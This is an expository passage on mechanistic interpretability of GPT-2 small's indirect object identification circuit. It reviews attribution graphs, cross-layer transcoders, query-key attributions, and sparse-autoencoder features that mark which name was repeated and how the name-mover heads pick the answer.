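Feature i affects the query at the destination, and feature j affects the key at the source. The number in brackets is again fixed by the weights, and it shows whether the head attends more or less when both features are active. The full sum also has terms for biases, positions and SAE errors.

In an invented example, two features shape the query of a name mover at END on the John-first prompt: "a name comes next", with strength 3, and "John is the repeated name", with strength 2. On the key side, a feature for names has strength 2 at both "John" and "Mary", and a feature for "John" has strength 1 at position 2. The fixed number is 0.5 for "a name comes next" paired with the names feature, −1.0 for "John is the repeated name" paired with the "John" feature, and 0 for all other pairs.

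- Score for "John" at position 2: 3 × 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 × 1.0 = 1.
- Score for "Mary" at position 4: 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.

If these were the only two positions, softmax would give "Mary" a weight of 0.88 and "John" a weight of 0.12. Without the feature for the repeated name, both scores would be 3 and each name would get half the weight.

With the attention weights frozen at 0.88 and 0.12, the graph has a strong edge from the "Mary" feature at position 4 to Mary's logit and a weaker one from the "John" feature to John's. It correctly shows what the head copied, but it omits the feature for the repeated name, which determined the answer. That feature affected only the attention weights, which are now constants.

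This is a general problem for IOI, because the name movers' queries determine which of the two names the model predicts. A graph with frozen attention can score highly without explaining how that name is selected, because it uses the full model's attention weights. Even a circuit containing little more than "Mary" and a name mover could recover much of Mary's logit.

Ge and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of tracing. They first trace the target back through frozen attention and transcoders. They then identify the important heads in the resulting graph, split those heads' attention scores into contributions from feature pairs, and trace the important features back through frozen attention. Each round can reveal more heads whose scores need to be split in the same way.

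Kissane and colleagues extended the sum by one step to cover a chain of heads. For the IOI circuit, they took the attention-output features of layer 5, passed them through the value and output matrices of S-inhibition head 8.6, and used the result as the query side for name mover 9.9. The resulting table shows how much each pair of a layer 5 feature and a residual-stream feature at the name's position raises or lowers the attention score.

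Researchers can also look for features that affect attention without running any prompt. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices to show how the feature would shift a position's query or key. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they studied, features took part in attention most strongly in the middle layers. This method covers only the next layer, so it couldn't find a chain like the one through head 8.6.

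The gradient estimates of Marks and colleagues let attention change, so they can still assign an effect to a feature that acts only on a query. But each estimate is a single number and doesn't show which key the feature interacted with. The estimate can also be far too small when the softmax is saturated. With two positions, the gradient of an attention weight A with respect to its pre-softmax score is A(1 − A), which is about 0.1 when A is 0.88 but only 0.001 when A is 0.999. In both cases, a large enough change in the score would redirect the head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses gradients to link small pieces of a model's weight matrices, lists this saturation among the known weaknesses of gradient estimates.

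### Attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic, an AI company, scaled up the approach with frozen attention in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs built on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Like an ordinary transcoder feature, a CLT feature reads the input of one MLP layer, but it helps to predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

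predicted output of MLP layer m = sum over layers l ≤ m of D(l→m) f(l)

Here f(l) holds the strengths of the features that read at layer l, and the columns of D(l→m) are the directions they write at layer m.

Graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are shorter than those built with ordinary transcoders. Models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another, and ordinary transcoders need a separate feature for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-link path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features in layer 1. Across a set of prompts, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. In the longer graph, however, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, and if the model works that way too, the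 CLT graph misses it.

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and replace its MLP layers with the CLT. Add the error back at every layer and position, and freeze attention and normalisation. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on this one prompt.
2. Create a node for each input token, each active feature, each error term and each likely output token.
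3. Set the edge from one node to another to the source's activation times the total weight of all frozen paths between them. A feature's incoming edges then add up to its value before the activation function.
4. Prune the graph, because even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

For the pruning, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node, divide them so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix M. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

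M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

In the invented graph, ignoring the biases, B supplies 3/3.5 = 86% of the input to T and C supplies 14%. A supplies 4/7 = 57% of the input to C and B supplies 43%. So the influence on T is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.43 = 0.92 for B, 0.14 for C, and 0.14 × 0.57 = 0.08 for A. B is the main node, as it is under hierarchical attribution. But this method uses absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer would also rank high and stay in the graph, which makes the method better suited to IOI.

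Matching the original model's output depends a good deal on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Without error correction, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's top prediction in half of the test cases. The test excluded easy cases, where the model was more than 80% confident.

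Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens rather than from error terms. It was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms, so partial explanations count toward it. It was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with ordinary transcoders.

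Later work has improved only slightly on these dictionaries' scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a CLT variant that divides a fixed number of active features flexibly among layers. On 100 prompts, its replacement score was 0.04 higher and its completeness score 0.008 higher than those of a version with the same number of active features in every layer.

Neither score counts unexplained attention as missing. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this gap with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. It doesn't show that the model attended there because the word before "Sally" was also "Aunt". They acknowledge that earlier methods could explain this and that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. IOI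 would surely be one of them. The graph would show that the earlier "Mary" led to the prediction "Mary", but not why the model chose "Mary" over "John", which is also in the sentence.

### Adding attention to the graph

In July 2025, the same group added the missing part in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025). Like Ge and colleagues, they split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which they called query-key (QK) attributions. They also had to find out which heads to examine, because Claude 3.5 Haiku has no published list of relevant heads like the one the IOI circuit provides.

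An edge in a transcoder graph can combine a huge number of routes. Even in GPT-2 small, a path can use one of twelve heads or none at each layer, which makes 13 options per layer. Two features separated by three layers have 13³ = 2,197 possible routes between them, and with nine layers there are more than ten billion. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features at every layer and linking only neighbouring layers, so that no edge involves a chain of heads. Each head's share of an edge, called its head loading, is then easy to compute:

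loading = f(source) × f(target) × A(t, s) × ( d(target) · O V d(source) )

The procedure is to trace the graph, find the heads with the largest loadings on an interesting edge, and list the feature pairs that contribute most to those heads' attention scores.

They considered three ways to place features at every layer: replacing attention layers with "multi-token transcoders", putting SAEs on the attention outputs alongside transcoders for the MLP layers, or putting SAEs on the residual stream. In the first two, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs, so they chose residual-stream SAEs. This choice brings back the non-linear MLP layers, so edges through them are no longer exact and may hold only for the prompt in question.

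On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" respond both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where they entered the keys of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is a stronger test than an ordinary ablation because it left the information the heads copy unchanged and altered only how they choose a position. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because others take over when some stop attending, as in the IOI circuit.

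QK attributions explain attention scores, not attention weights. Softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to "Mary" because something lowers the score of "John". Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for all positions, including negative attributions, but someone still has to look through them for such effects. This matters for IOI because the S-inhibition heads reduce the name mover heads' attention to the repeated name.

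Another option is to make attention itself simpler. He et al. combined their substitutes for attention layers with transcoders in a two-layer model, so that every layer consisted of sparse parts. The resulting graph clearly shows how the model continues a repeated sequence. They found nothing more interesting, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities, and left larger models to future work.

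*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, by training GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections have no effect. The sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the total attribution. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the retrained model may solve a task differently, so researchers would have to check any circuit found in it against the original GPT-2.

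None of this is standard yet. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* includes the pieces of attention layers as nodes but uses gradients to link them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses an open-source tool for building transcoder graphs, still freezes attention. So does *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model.

### Published graphs of IOI

In 2024, Ge and colleagues published two feature graphs of IOI, one for the John-first sentence and one for the Mary-first sentence, with "the bag" in place of "a drink". They built the graphs with hierarchical attribution and explained the important attention scores through pairs of features. Their work fits Kamath and colleagues' description of the work closest to their own, an earlier analysis of IOI heads in transcoder graphs. Kamath and colleagues note that this analysis relied on heads already known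 from manual analysis, so it did not have to find them among all possible routes.

Each graph describes a single prompt, and Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis may not carry over to other inputs. They also call their reading of the John-first graph "non-rigorous". The graphs leave out error terms, so they can't show how much of the computation the features don't capture.

Anthropic-style attribution graphs have rarely been applied to IOI. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, a suitable model for studying IOI. But it studied a different task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire chose this task because its known circuit relies heavily on MLP layers, which CLTs are designed to analyse. *Intrinsically Interpretable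 Attention via Sparse Post-Training* includes IOI among its tasks, but its example attribution graph is for "The opposite of 'large' is".

No one appears to have published an IOI graph that combines a CLT with QK attributions, although the necessary tools have existed since 2025. Such a graph could show what the MLP layers contribute, which the circuit of heads does not show. The 2024 results of Ge and colleagues and of Kissane and colleagues are still the most detailed on attention in GPT-2 small.

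## How the model marks which name was repeated

Patching whole heads showed that the duplicate token and induction heads write the position signal at S2, but it didn't show what the signal encodes. In 2024, two groups using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reached much the same conclusion, that the signal mostly seems to record whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". The first "John" comes before "and" in the John-first prompt and after it in the Mary-first prompt.

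### The names before the repetition

The model represents the two names differently even before "John" recurs. Ge and colleagues found this by comparing their two graphs of IOI, one for each order of the names. On the John-first prompt, "Mary" at position 4 activates a feature they call Consecutive Entity, which marks the B in a phrase of the form "A and B". This feature combines features for the word "Mary" with features indicating that the previous word was "and".

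On the Mary-first prompt, "Mary" is at position 2. Attention runs only backwards, so nothing at that position can indicate that "and" comes next. Instead, "Mary" activates a Centered Entity feature, which responds to the first occurrence of a name or object that seems important. According to a description generated by GPT-4, this feature marks people or objects that are probably the main topic of the text.

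These labels are based on one prompt for each order. The Consecutive Entity feature has some independent support, because Kissane and colleagues found two features in the residual stream entering layer 9 that also seem to respond to names after "and".

The features for the words themselves probably depend heavily on the first MLP layer. In a separate example, Ge and colleagues traced how the model completes the second "Web" in a text about "WebM" video. Transcoder features from the first MLP layer represented the tokens "Web" and "M", and both contributed heavily to the result. If the same layer writes the usable form of "John" and "Mary", later heads would have trouble telling the names apart without its output. That would help explain why replacing this output with its average over ABC prompts changes the sign of the logit difference, though the sign change doesn't show which later step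 failed.

### Detecting a repeated token

Much of the mechanism GPT-2 small uses to mark the repeated name tracks repeated tokens of any kind. The three-step rule for IOI, which finds the names and then discards any that occurs twice, is therefore a simplification, and the model doesn't seem to work in that order. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to earlier copies of random tokens, so they don't need to identify "John" as a name before detecting that it has already occurred. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 respond to repeated random tokens too. Wang and colleagues found both among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token in those random sequences, so these two heads copy as well as attend.

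The SAE features show a similar pattern. In layer 3, Kissane and colleagues found many duplicate token features, which are active on repeated tokens and get much of their activation from the earlier copy. Induction features instead draw on the token after the earlier copy. Eight of the ten features in which head 3.0 has the largest share are duplicate token features.

Head 0.1 fits the duplicate-token label less well. Its top six features all respond to the word "of". Nine of the top ten features for head 0.5, which is not in the published circuit, concern duplicate tokens. Head 0.1 may have another role on ordinary text, or the layer 0 dictionary may describe it badly, since that dictionary also fails on IOI.

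Wang and colleagues wanted to test whether the query and key matrices of the duplicate token heads compare the identities of two tokens, and whether the value and output matrices copy information about position. They omitted both tests for lack of time.

More recent work starts from the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split a model's weight matrices into components that each read one direction and write another. To rank possible links between components in different heads or layers, they calculate

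interaction = average( g₂ × e₁ ) × ( u₁ · v₂ )

The earlier component writes an amount e₁ along its direction u₁. The later component reads along v₂, and g₂ indicates whether it is active. The score is large when both components are active on the same tokens and u₁ matches v₂.

Cao and colleagues applied this method to the IOI circuit without training on any labels from earlier work. They found a component for duplicate names in head 3.0 and an induction component in head 5.5, both of which feed into S-inhibition head 8.6. This result comes from a different kind of decomposition, so it is good support for the route found in the 2022 patching experiments, but it doesn't settle what information travels along that route.

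### Three features in layer 5

To find out what the induction heads write, Kissane and colleagues started with layer 5, which contains head 5.5. Their SAE reconstructs this layer's output well enough on IOI prompts for the features to be worth testing. They used the following procedure:

1. Write the layer's attention output at S2 as a sum of SAE features plus the error term.
2. Set one feature to zero, keep everything else in the sum, and let the rest of the model run.
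3. Record how much the logit difference between the two names changes.
4. Repeat for every feature, and average over prompts separately for each order of the names.

Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature than for a whole head's output, because a feature is already absent from most tokens. Setting it to zero is like removing one property from the description of "John".

Hundreds of features were active at S2 on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. The error term had a minor effect compared with these three. Path patching from the features to the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the same three, so they affect the answer through these heads, as earlier work would suggest.

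| Feature in layer 5 | Important on | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| 7515 | John-first prompts | A repeated token that first stood before "and" |
| 27535 | John-first prompts | A repeated token that first stood before "and" |
| 44256 | Mary-first prompts | A repeated token that first stood after "and" |

The descriptions are based on the texts that most activate each feature, and Kissane and colleagues call these investigations shallow. However, the researchers selected the features by their effect on the answer before looking at what activated them, so the labels weren't chosen to fit a theory about "and".

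A drop of 0.2 is small next to a normal logit difference of about 3.5, but the experiment removes only one feature from one layer. On the John-first prompt, removing feature 7515 leaves 27535 in place, and layers 0, 3 and 6 can still supply information about the repetition. Because the drop is small, these ablations identify candidates for the position signal but can't show that the three features account for all of it.

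The features also show why attention patterns alone were not enough. Head 5.5 appears to be the main source of all three. In both name orders, it attends from S2 to the token after S1, which looks like ordinary induction, but its output activates different features depending on the order.

### Related features in layers 3 and 6

Kissane and colleagues repeated the ablations in other layers and found more features of the same kind. These features had the largest effects in their layers, and the researchers found them without searching for features involving "and".

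In layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, feature 13836 responds to a repeated name that first appeared before "and". Feature 17410 does the same for repeated tokens in general, including inexact repeats. So at least one feature in the chain is specific to names, even though the earlier duplicate token heads are not.

In layer 3, which contains duplicate token head 3.0, they found feature 7803. It is active on a repeated token, but the paper's descriptions conflict on whether "and" or "or" comes before or after the token's earlier occurrence. It comes after in the main text and before in the caption to the examples. The examples support the caption, since the feature is active on a later "Tom" after an earlier "and Tom", and on "satellite" after an earlier "or satellite".

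The caption's version is also the only one that fits the mechanism. Feature 7803 gets its strength mainly from the position of the earlier copy, which contains no information about the words after it. That position can carry the information that "and" came before the first "John", as on the Mary-first prompt, but not that "and" came after it, as on the John-first prompt.

### Testing the idea without SAEs

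The features suggested that the position signal depends only on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this hypothesis by patching whole attention outputs, so that the result wouldn't depend on the SAEs or on their own labels for the features.

They took an IOI prompt and made a second version with three changes:

- They replaced each name with another random name, which removes the token signal.
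- They added filler text such as "It was a nice day" at the start, which changes the absolute position of every name.
- They added more filler between S1 and S2, which changes the distance between the two mentions.

In the second version of the prompt, the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The researchers then ran the original prompt, but replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from the second version. If the heads in these layers signal an absolute position or a distance, the patched model should lose much of its preference for the correct name.

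They scored the result on a scale between the normal model and a model in which these same outputs are set to zero:

share recovered = ( patched − zeroed ) / ( normal − zeroed )

Each term is an average logit difference. The patched model recovered 93%, although the two prompts had little in common apart from their structure.

A second experiment changed only "and". The new prompt had the same names in the same places, but joined them with "alongside", as in "When John alongside Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching from this prompt recovered only about 43%. One changed word did far more damage than three larger changes that kept the word. Other substitutes gave similar results:

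| Replacement for "and" | Share of logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| , (comma) | 34.5% |
| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

The average of the six is 42%, so "alongside" was a fair choice for the main experiment. "Plus" may do best because it is closest to "and" in meaning. Some substitutes make the sentence ungrammatical, as in "When John including Mary went to the store", so part of the damage could come from the bad grammar rather than from the missing "and".

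These percentages measure how much of the contribution from layers 5 and 6 survives, not how often the model answers correctly. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference is normally 3.5 and falls to 1.5 when both outputs are zero. A recovery of 93% is then a logit difference of 1.5 + 0.93 × 2 = 3.36. The 43.6% recovery after the "alongside" patch is 2.37, so the model would still give "Mary" a clearly higher logit than the other name.

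The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary, because zero ablation removes more than the position signal. If a more neutral replacement left the logit difference at 2.5 instead of 1.5, the same two results would score 86% and −13%. The percentages depend heavily on the baseline, but the prompt with three changes scores higher than the one with "alongside" whichever baseline is used.

### Why "and" could carry the signal

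The attention pattern of the induction heads may explain this. They attend to the token after S1, which is "and" on the John-first prompt and "went" on the Mary-first prompt.

In the "WebM" example, an induction head at the second "Web" attends to the "M" after the first "Web" and copies information about that token. One feature for "M" from the first MLP layer supplied 35.0% of the strength of the induction feature at the second "Web". Seven others, which indicate either "M" or any single capital letter, supplied another 33.0%. Most of this came through head 5.1, which isn't in the IOI circuit, though head 5.5, an induction head in the same layer, is.

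Ge and colleagues describe the same process on the John-first prompt. An "And" Induction feature at S2 collects information about "and" from position 3, which indicates that "and" came after the first "John". Later heads can use this information to locate that "John".

This could work without the model representing a position. All 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used join the names with "and", and the word after the second name is always "went", "had", "were", "got" or "found". A head that copies the word after S1 will therefore copy "and" if the repeated name came first, or a verb if it came second. This part of the explanation is an inference, because no experiment described here has tested whether copying that word is enough to produce the position signal.

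An explanation based only on the identity of the word after "John" is probably incomplete for Mary-first prompts. In those prompts, that word is "went", whether "and" or "alongside" joins the names. If only its identity mattered, replacing "and" would do no harm on Mary-first prompts. Average recovery would then be at least 50%, assuming that the two orders count equally and that the replacement doesn't make John-first prompts do worse than zero ablation. Recovery is below 50% for five of the six substitutions.

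Ge and colleagues found a feature that could explain the extra damage. On the Mary-first prompt, this feature is active at "went", the token after "John", and indicates that a phrase of the form "A and B" has just occurred. It draws on several earlier tokens, mainly "and". The induction heads then copy this information to S2. The duplicate token heads can get it more directly from S1, which comes just after "and" on this prompt. This is consistent with feature 7803 in layer 3.

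But the substitutes might reverse the signal on John-first prompts. Because "alongside" is not "and", later heads could treat it like a verb and turn attention away from the wrong name. Recovery could then fall below zero on those prompts and bring the average below 50%. Reporting the results separately for each name order would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the tests rule out

Absolute position is the easiest candidate to reject. When Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer beginnings, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after). They concluded that the signal was probably the distance between S1 and S2, which is eight tokens on the John-first prompt and six on the Mary-first prompt. But their longer sentences kept that distance the same, so the test couldn't separate distance from other explanations. The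 filler that Kissane and colleagues put between the two mentions changed the distance, and the signal survived, so layers 5 and 6 can't mainly encode distance.

A name's order is harder to separate from its relation to "and", because in every standard IOI prompt the first name comes before "and" and the second comes after it. The prompt with three changes preserved both facts, so the 93% result is equally compatible with a signal based on either. Only the substitution experiments distinguish the two. Much of the effect disappeared in those experiments even though the order stayed the same, which is evidence against a signal based purely on order.

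These results don't show that order is irrelevant. Patching from "alongside" recovered 43%, whereas one might expect close to nothing if only "and" mattered and no other word could stand in for it. That 43% could come from a separate signal for order, or from the model treating "alongside" as a weaker version of "and". The relatively high score for "plus" fits the second explanation. Kissane and colleagues' claim that the signal is "solely determined" by the name's position relative to "and" is therefore stronger than their results support.

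The tests also covered only layers 5 and 6. Heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 kept their original outputs at S2 throughout, and they may carry a different kind of signal. Feature 7803 suggests that layer 3 uses "and" too, but Kissane and colleagues didn't test that layer by substitution.

The distinction has little practical effect on ordinary IOI prompts, and later work often ignores it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still models the position signal as whether the subject came first or second. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) keeps the original description of the induction heads, that they indicate where the first mention was. All three accounts give the same answer when "and" joins the two names, so neither description is wrong on those sentences.

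Sentences that put both names on the same side of "and" would be a better test. In "After lunch and a walk, John met Mary, and John gave a drink to", both names first appear between the two "and"s. They still have a clear order, but neither is directly next to an "and" there. If the induction heads still produced a usable position signal at the second "John", that signal would have to contain more than the name's place in an "A and B" phrase.

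## How the model selects the name to output

Features at the second "John" (S2) indicate whether the name first appeared before or after "and". S-inhibition heads copy this information to END, where it enters the queries of the name movers. The experiments on whole heads showed this, but they couldn't show how information about "John" leads a head to attend to "Mary".

### A path through heads 8.6 and 9.9

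Kissane and colleagues applied their feature-pair method to the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. One feature in each pair comes from S2 and enters 9.9's query, and the other comes from the name's position and enters the key. They examined the score for the second name in the sentence, which is "Mary" on the John-first prompt and "John" on the Mary-first prompt.

| | John-first | Mary-first |
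|---|---|---|
| Second name | Mary, the answer | John, the repeated name |
| Main features in the query | 7515 and 27535: repeated token that first stood before "and" | 44256 and 3047: repeated token that first stood after "and" |
| Main features in the key | 16927 and 4444: name after "and" | 16927 and 4444: name after "and" |
| Effect on attention to the second name | Raises it | Lowers it |

The key features are the same on both prompts because they respond to any name that follows "and". The query features raise attention to that name if the repeated name first appeared before "and", and lower it if the repeated name first appeared after "and". The head doesn't need to compare "John" with "Mary" in either case.

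Three of the four query features are the ones Kissane and colleagues had already found by removing features at S2 one at a time, and the fourth, feature 3047, is new. The attribution doesn't use the results of those ablations, so the overlap is good evidence that those three features matter.

The calculation assumes that head 8.6 attends to S2. It shows what head 9.9 would do with the features that 8.6 moves, but not why 8.6 moves them.

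### When an S-inhibition head promotes the right name

Wang and colleagues named the S-inhibition heads for reducing attention to the repeated name. Head 8.6 does this on the Mary-first prompt. On the John-first prompt, the traced features instead raise attention to the right answer, an effect Kissane and colleagues call "IO-boosting". They conclude that the model uses slightly different algorithms for the two name orders.

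The original experiment couldn't show whether the S-inhibition heads normally raise the name movers' attention score for "Mary" or lower their score for "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to "John", but because attention weights add up to one, that would happen in either case.

The two mechanisms still have different effects when other words also receive attention. Suppose "John", "Mary" and "When" start with equal scores, so each gets a third of a name mover's attention.

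| Change in score | Mary | John | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's score rises by 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| John's score falls by 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Mary gets 7.4 times as much attention as John in both cases, but the difference between their attention weights is 0.68 with promotion and only 0.41 with inhibition. This difference matters because a name mover writes each name roughly in proportion to its attention weight. With inhibition, much of the attention taken from John goes to "When", which doesn't help the model predict the answer.

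The four query features and two key features form eight pairs, which together explain 62% of the variance in the path's scores over 100 prompts. All the entries that involve an error term from either dictionary explain about 15%, so the result doesn't depend mainly on the parts of the activations that the dictionaries missed.

The 62% is less informative than it looks, though, because most of the variance could come from the difference between the two name orders. The eight pairs cover both orders, so the 100 prompts presumably do too. Suppose that two John-first prompts score 3 and 5, and two Mary-first prompts score −3 and −5. Predicting 4 for every John-first prompt and −4 for every Mary-first prompt would explain 94% of the variance (1 − 1/17), but not why one John-first prompt scores higher than another. Measuring the variance explained within each order would be a harder test.

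The path is also one of 48 of its kind, because four layers contain duplicate token or induction heads, and there are four S-inhibition heads and three name movers (4 × 4 × 3 = 48). Wang and colleagues' patching shows that several of these heads matter together, but not that they all use features in the same way as heads 8.6 and 9.9.

Finally, this evidence comes from attribution, not intervention. A direct test would remove feature 7515's contribution from head 9.9's query alone and check whether attention to "Mary" falls. Kamath and colleagues later ran a similar test in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but on the key side and with a different prompt.

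### Two feature circuits for two name orders

Ge and colleagues approached the same question from the output, with one feature graph for each name order. They describe the John-first circuit through four groups of features:

- **A, at position 4.** "Mary" follows "and", so it activates a Consecutive Entity feature.
- **B, at S2.** The second "John" activates an "And" Induction feature. This raises the logit of "and", although the next word is "gave", and indicates that "and" followed the first "John".
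- **C, at END.** The word "to" usually comes before a person or thing. It activates an association feature that helps to retrieve an earlier entity, and the information from group B directs the retrieval to the entity after "and".
- **D, at END.** The name movers attend to the Consecutive Entity feature at position 4 and copy "Mary".

In group C, Ge and colleagues found Entity Indicator features, which are active on prepositions and transitive verbs and indicate that an entity probably comes next. Most IOI experiments would miss the contribution of these features. An ABC prompt also ends in "to", so the features would be active there too, and replacing a head's output with its value on an ABC prompt would leave their contribution almost unchanged.

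The model uses a different route for the Mary-first prompt because the answer no longer follows "and". The Centered Entity feature marks "Mary", and induction heads move information to S2 that the first "John" ended an "A and B" phrase. At END, this information activates a Centered Entity Association feature, and the name movers then attend to the Centered Entity feature at "Mary".

Ge and colleagues give two explanations of how the model takes this route. In the main text, they say the repeated "John" suppresses the feature that would have retrieved the entity after "and". In the appendix, they say information about the "A and B" phrase activates the association feature for the entity before "and". These could both be true, but they predict different results from an ablation. Removing the signal from S2 should make the model attend to the name after "and" if suppression is responsible, but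 should mainly weaken attention to "Mary" if activation is responsible.

The two routes are also asymmetric. The Centered Entity feature can't indicate that "and" comes next, so the name movers must rely on a less specific cue on the Mary-first prompt. Ge and colleagues consider this reasonable, since another central entity earlier in the text could also be a correct answer.

In the paper's appendix, the features for the words "John", "and" and "Mary", the Entity Indicator features and the features marking a word that follows "John" have the same roles in both circuits. The circuits differ in how the model marks the answer and how it later finds that mark. The paper's statement that they consist of "completely different SAE features" is therefore too strong.

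On the John-first prompt, both studies find that a signal from S2 directs attention to the name after "and". On the Mary-first prompt, Kissane and colleagues find reduced attention to "John", while Ge and colleagues emphasise retrieval of "Mary". These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Kissane and colleagues reported only the score for the second name, which is "John" here, so they couldn't have found a feature that raises attention to "Mary". Ge and colleagues started from Mary's logit and traced the attention that helps to produce it. The simplest reading is that both effects occur, but neither study measured which is larger.

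### Where the lists of heads differ

Ge and colleagues report strong agreement between their circuits and the published circuit of heads. The agreement is real but partial.

| Class | Circuit found by patching heads (2022) | Heads behind the feature circuits (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | None listed |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
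| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None listed |

Seven of the ten heads in the right-hand column are in the published circuit. Heads 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6 are not, although "4.1" could be a misprint for 4.11. The negative name movers are missing because hierarchical attribution deletes whatever lowers the target. The duplicate token heads may have fallen below the pruning threshold on these two prompts, but Ge and colleagues don't discuss them.

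The absence of head 8.6 matters more, because Kissane and colleagues traced the signal through that head. In 2026, Cao and colleagues also found components that feed the repetition signal into 8.6, so it seems to belong in the circuit. The two feature studies therefore agree on what the signal does but not on which S-inhibition heads carry it. A head that matters on average can contribute little on a single prompt, which would be enough to explain the difference.

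### What head 10.0 reads

Layer 10 contains the third name mover, head 10.0, which runs after heads 9.6 and 9.9 have written their answer. Makelov and colleagues analysed it with their supervised dictionaries, in which one vector stands for each IO name, one for each S name and one for each name order. They split the head's attention scores at "John" and "Mary" into pairs of these vectors, and found that only three kinds of pair have a clear effect:

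- The S name in the query matches the S name in the key at S1 and lowers attention there.
- The name order in the query matches the name order in the key at both names.
- The IO name in the query matches the IO name in the key at the IO position and lowers attention there too.

The last of these is surprising, since it reduces attention to the right answer. To find its source, Makelov and colleagues calculated how much each attribute in the outputs of earlier heads adds to 10.0's query. The S-inhibition heads supply the name order and the S name, while 9.6 and 9.9 supply the IO name. Neither group adds much to what the other supplies. So when 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" at END, they reduce 10.0's attention to "Mary".

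An invented example shows why head 10.0 still picks the right name. Suppose the name order adds 1.5 to Mary's score and subtracts 1.5 from John's, and each of the two name matches subtracts 1.

- Mary: 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
- John: −1.5 − 1 = −2.5.

The difference is 3, the same as the name order would produce by itself, because the penalties on the two names cancel. Makelov and colleagues conclude the same about the real head, and this fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal has a larger effect than the token signal. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 show no such penalty on the IO name.

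The penalty could also make 10.0 act as a partial backup. In the example, if 9.6 and 9.9 stopped writing "Mary", its score would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, and 10.0 would attend to it more. Backup name movers respond in the same direction when the other name movers fail. But McDougall and colleagues found that most of them don't simply react to the prediction of "Mary", so they may use a different mechanism.

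This analysis can't settle whether the two name orders use different algorithms. Each order's vector measures how far the average activation for that order lies from the average over both. If the two orders are equally common, the vectors are exact opposites:

u(Mary-first) = −u(John-first)

The query and key vectors both change sign when the order changes, so their product stays the same. The method therefore has to assign the same amount of promotion and inhibition to both prompts, even if the model relies on promotion in one and inhibition in the other.

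This analysis uses the model's actual weights, but the features are averages over labels that people chose, and Makelov and colleagues traced only direct effects between heads. Removing the IO name from head 10.0's query changes the logit difference, but they didn't report how this affects the head's attention.

### From a position to a name

A name mover has to find a position and then copy whatever name is there. The features that Makelov and colleagues found with their SAEs match these two steps. Most features in the name movers' keys describe a position (first or second name) or a combination of position and name, while most features in the values describe only the name. The query can therefore select a position, and the value at that position supplies the name, such as "Mary".

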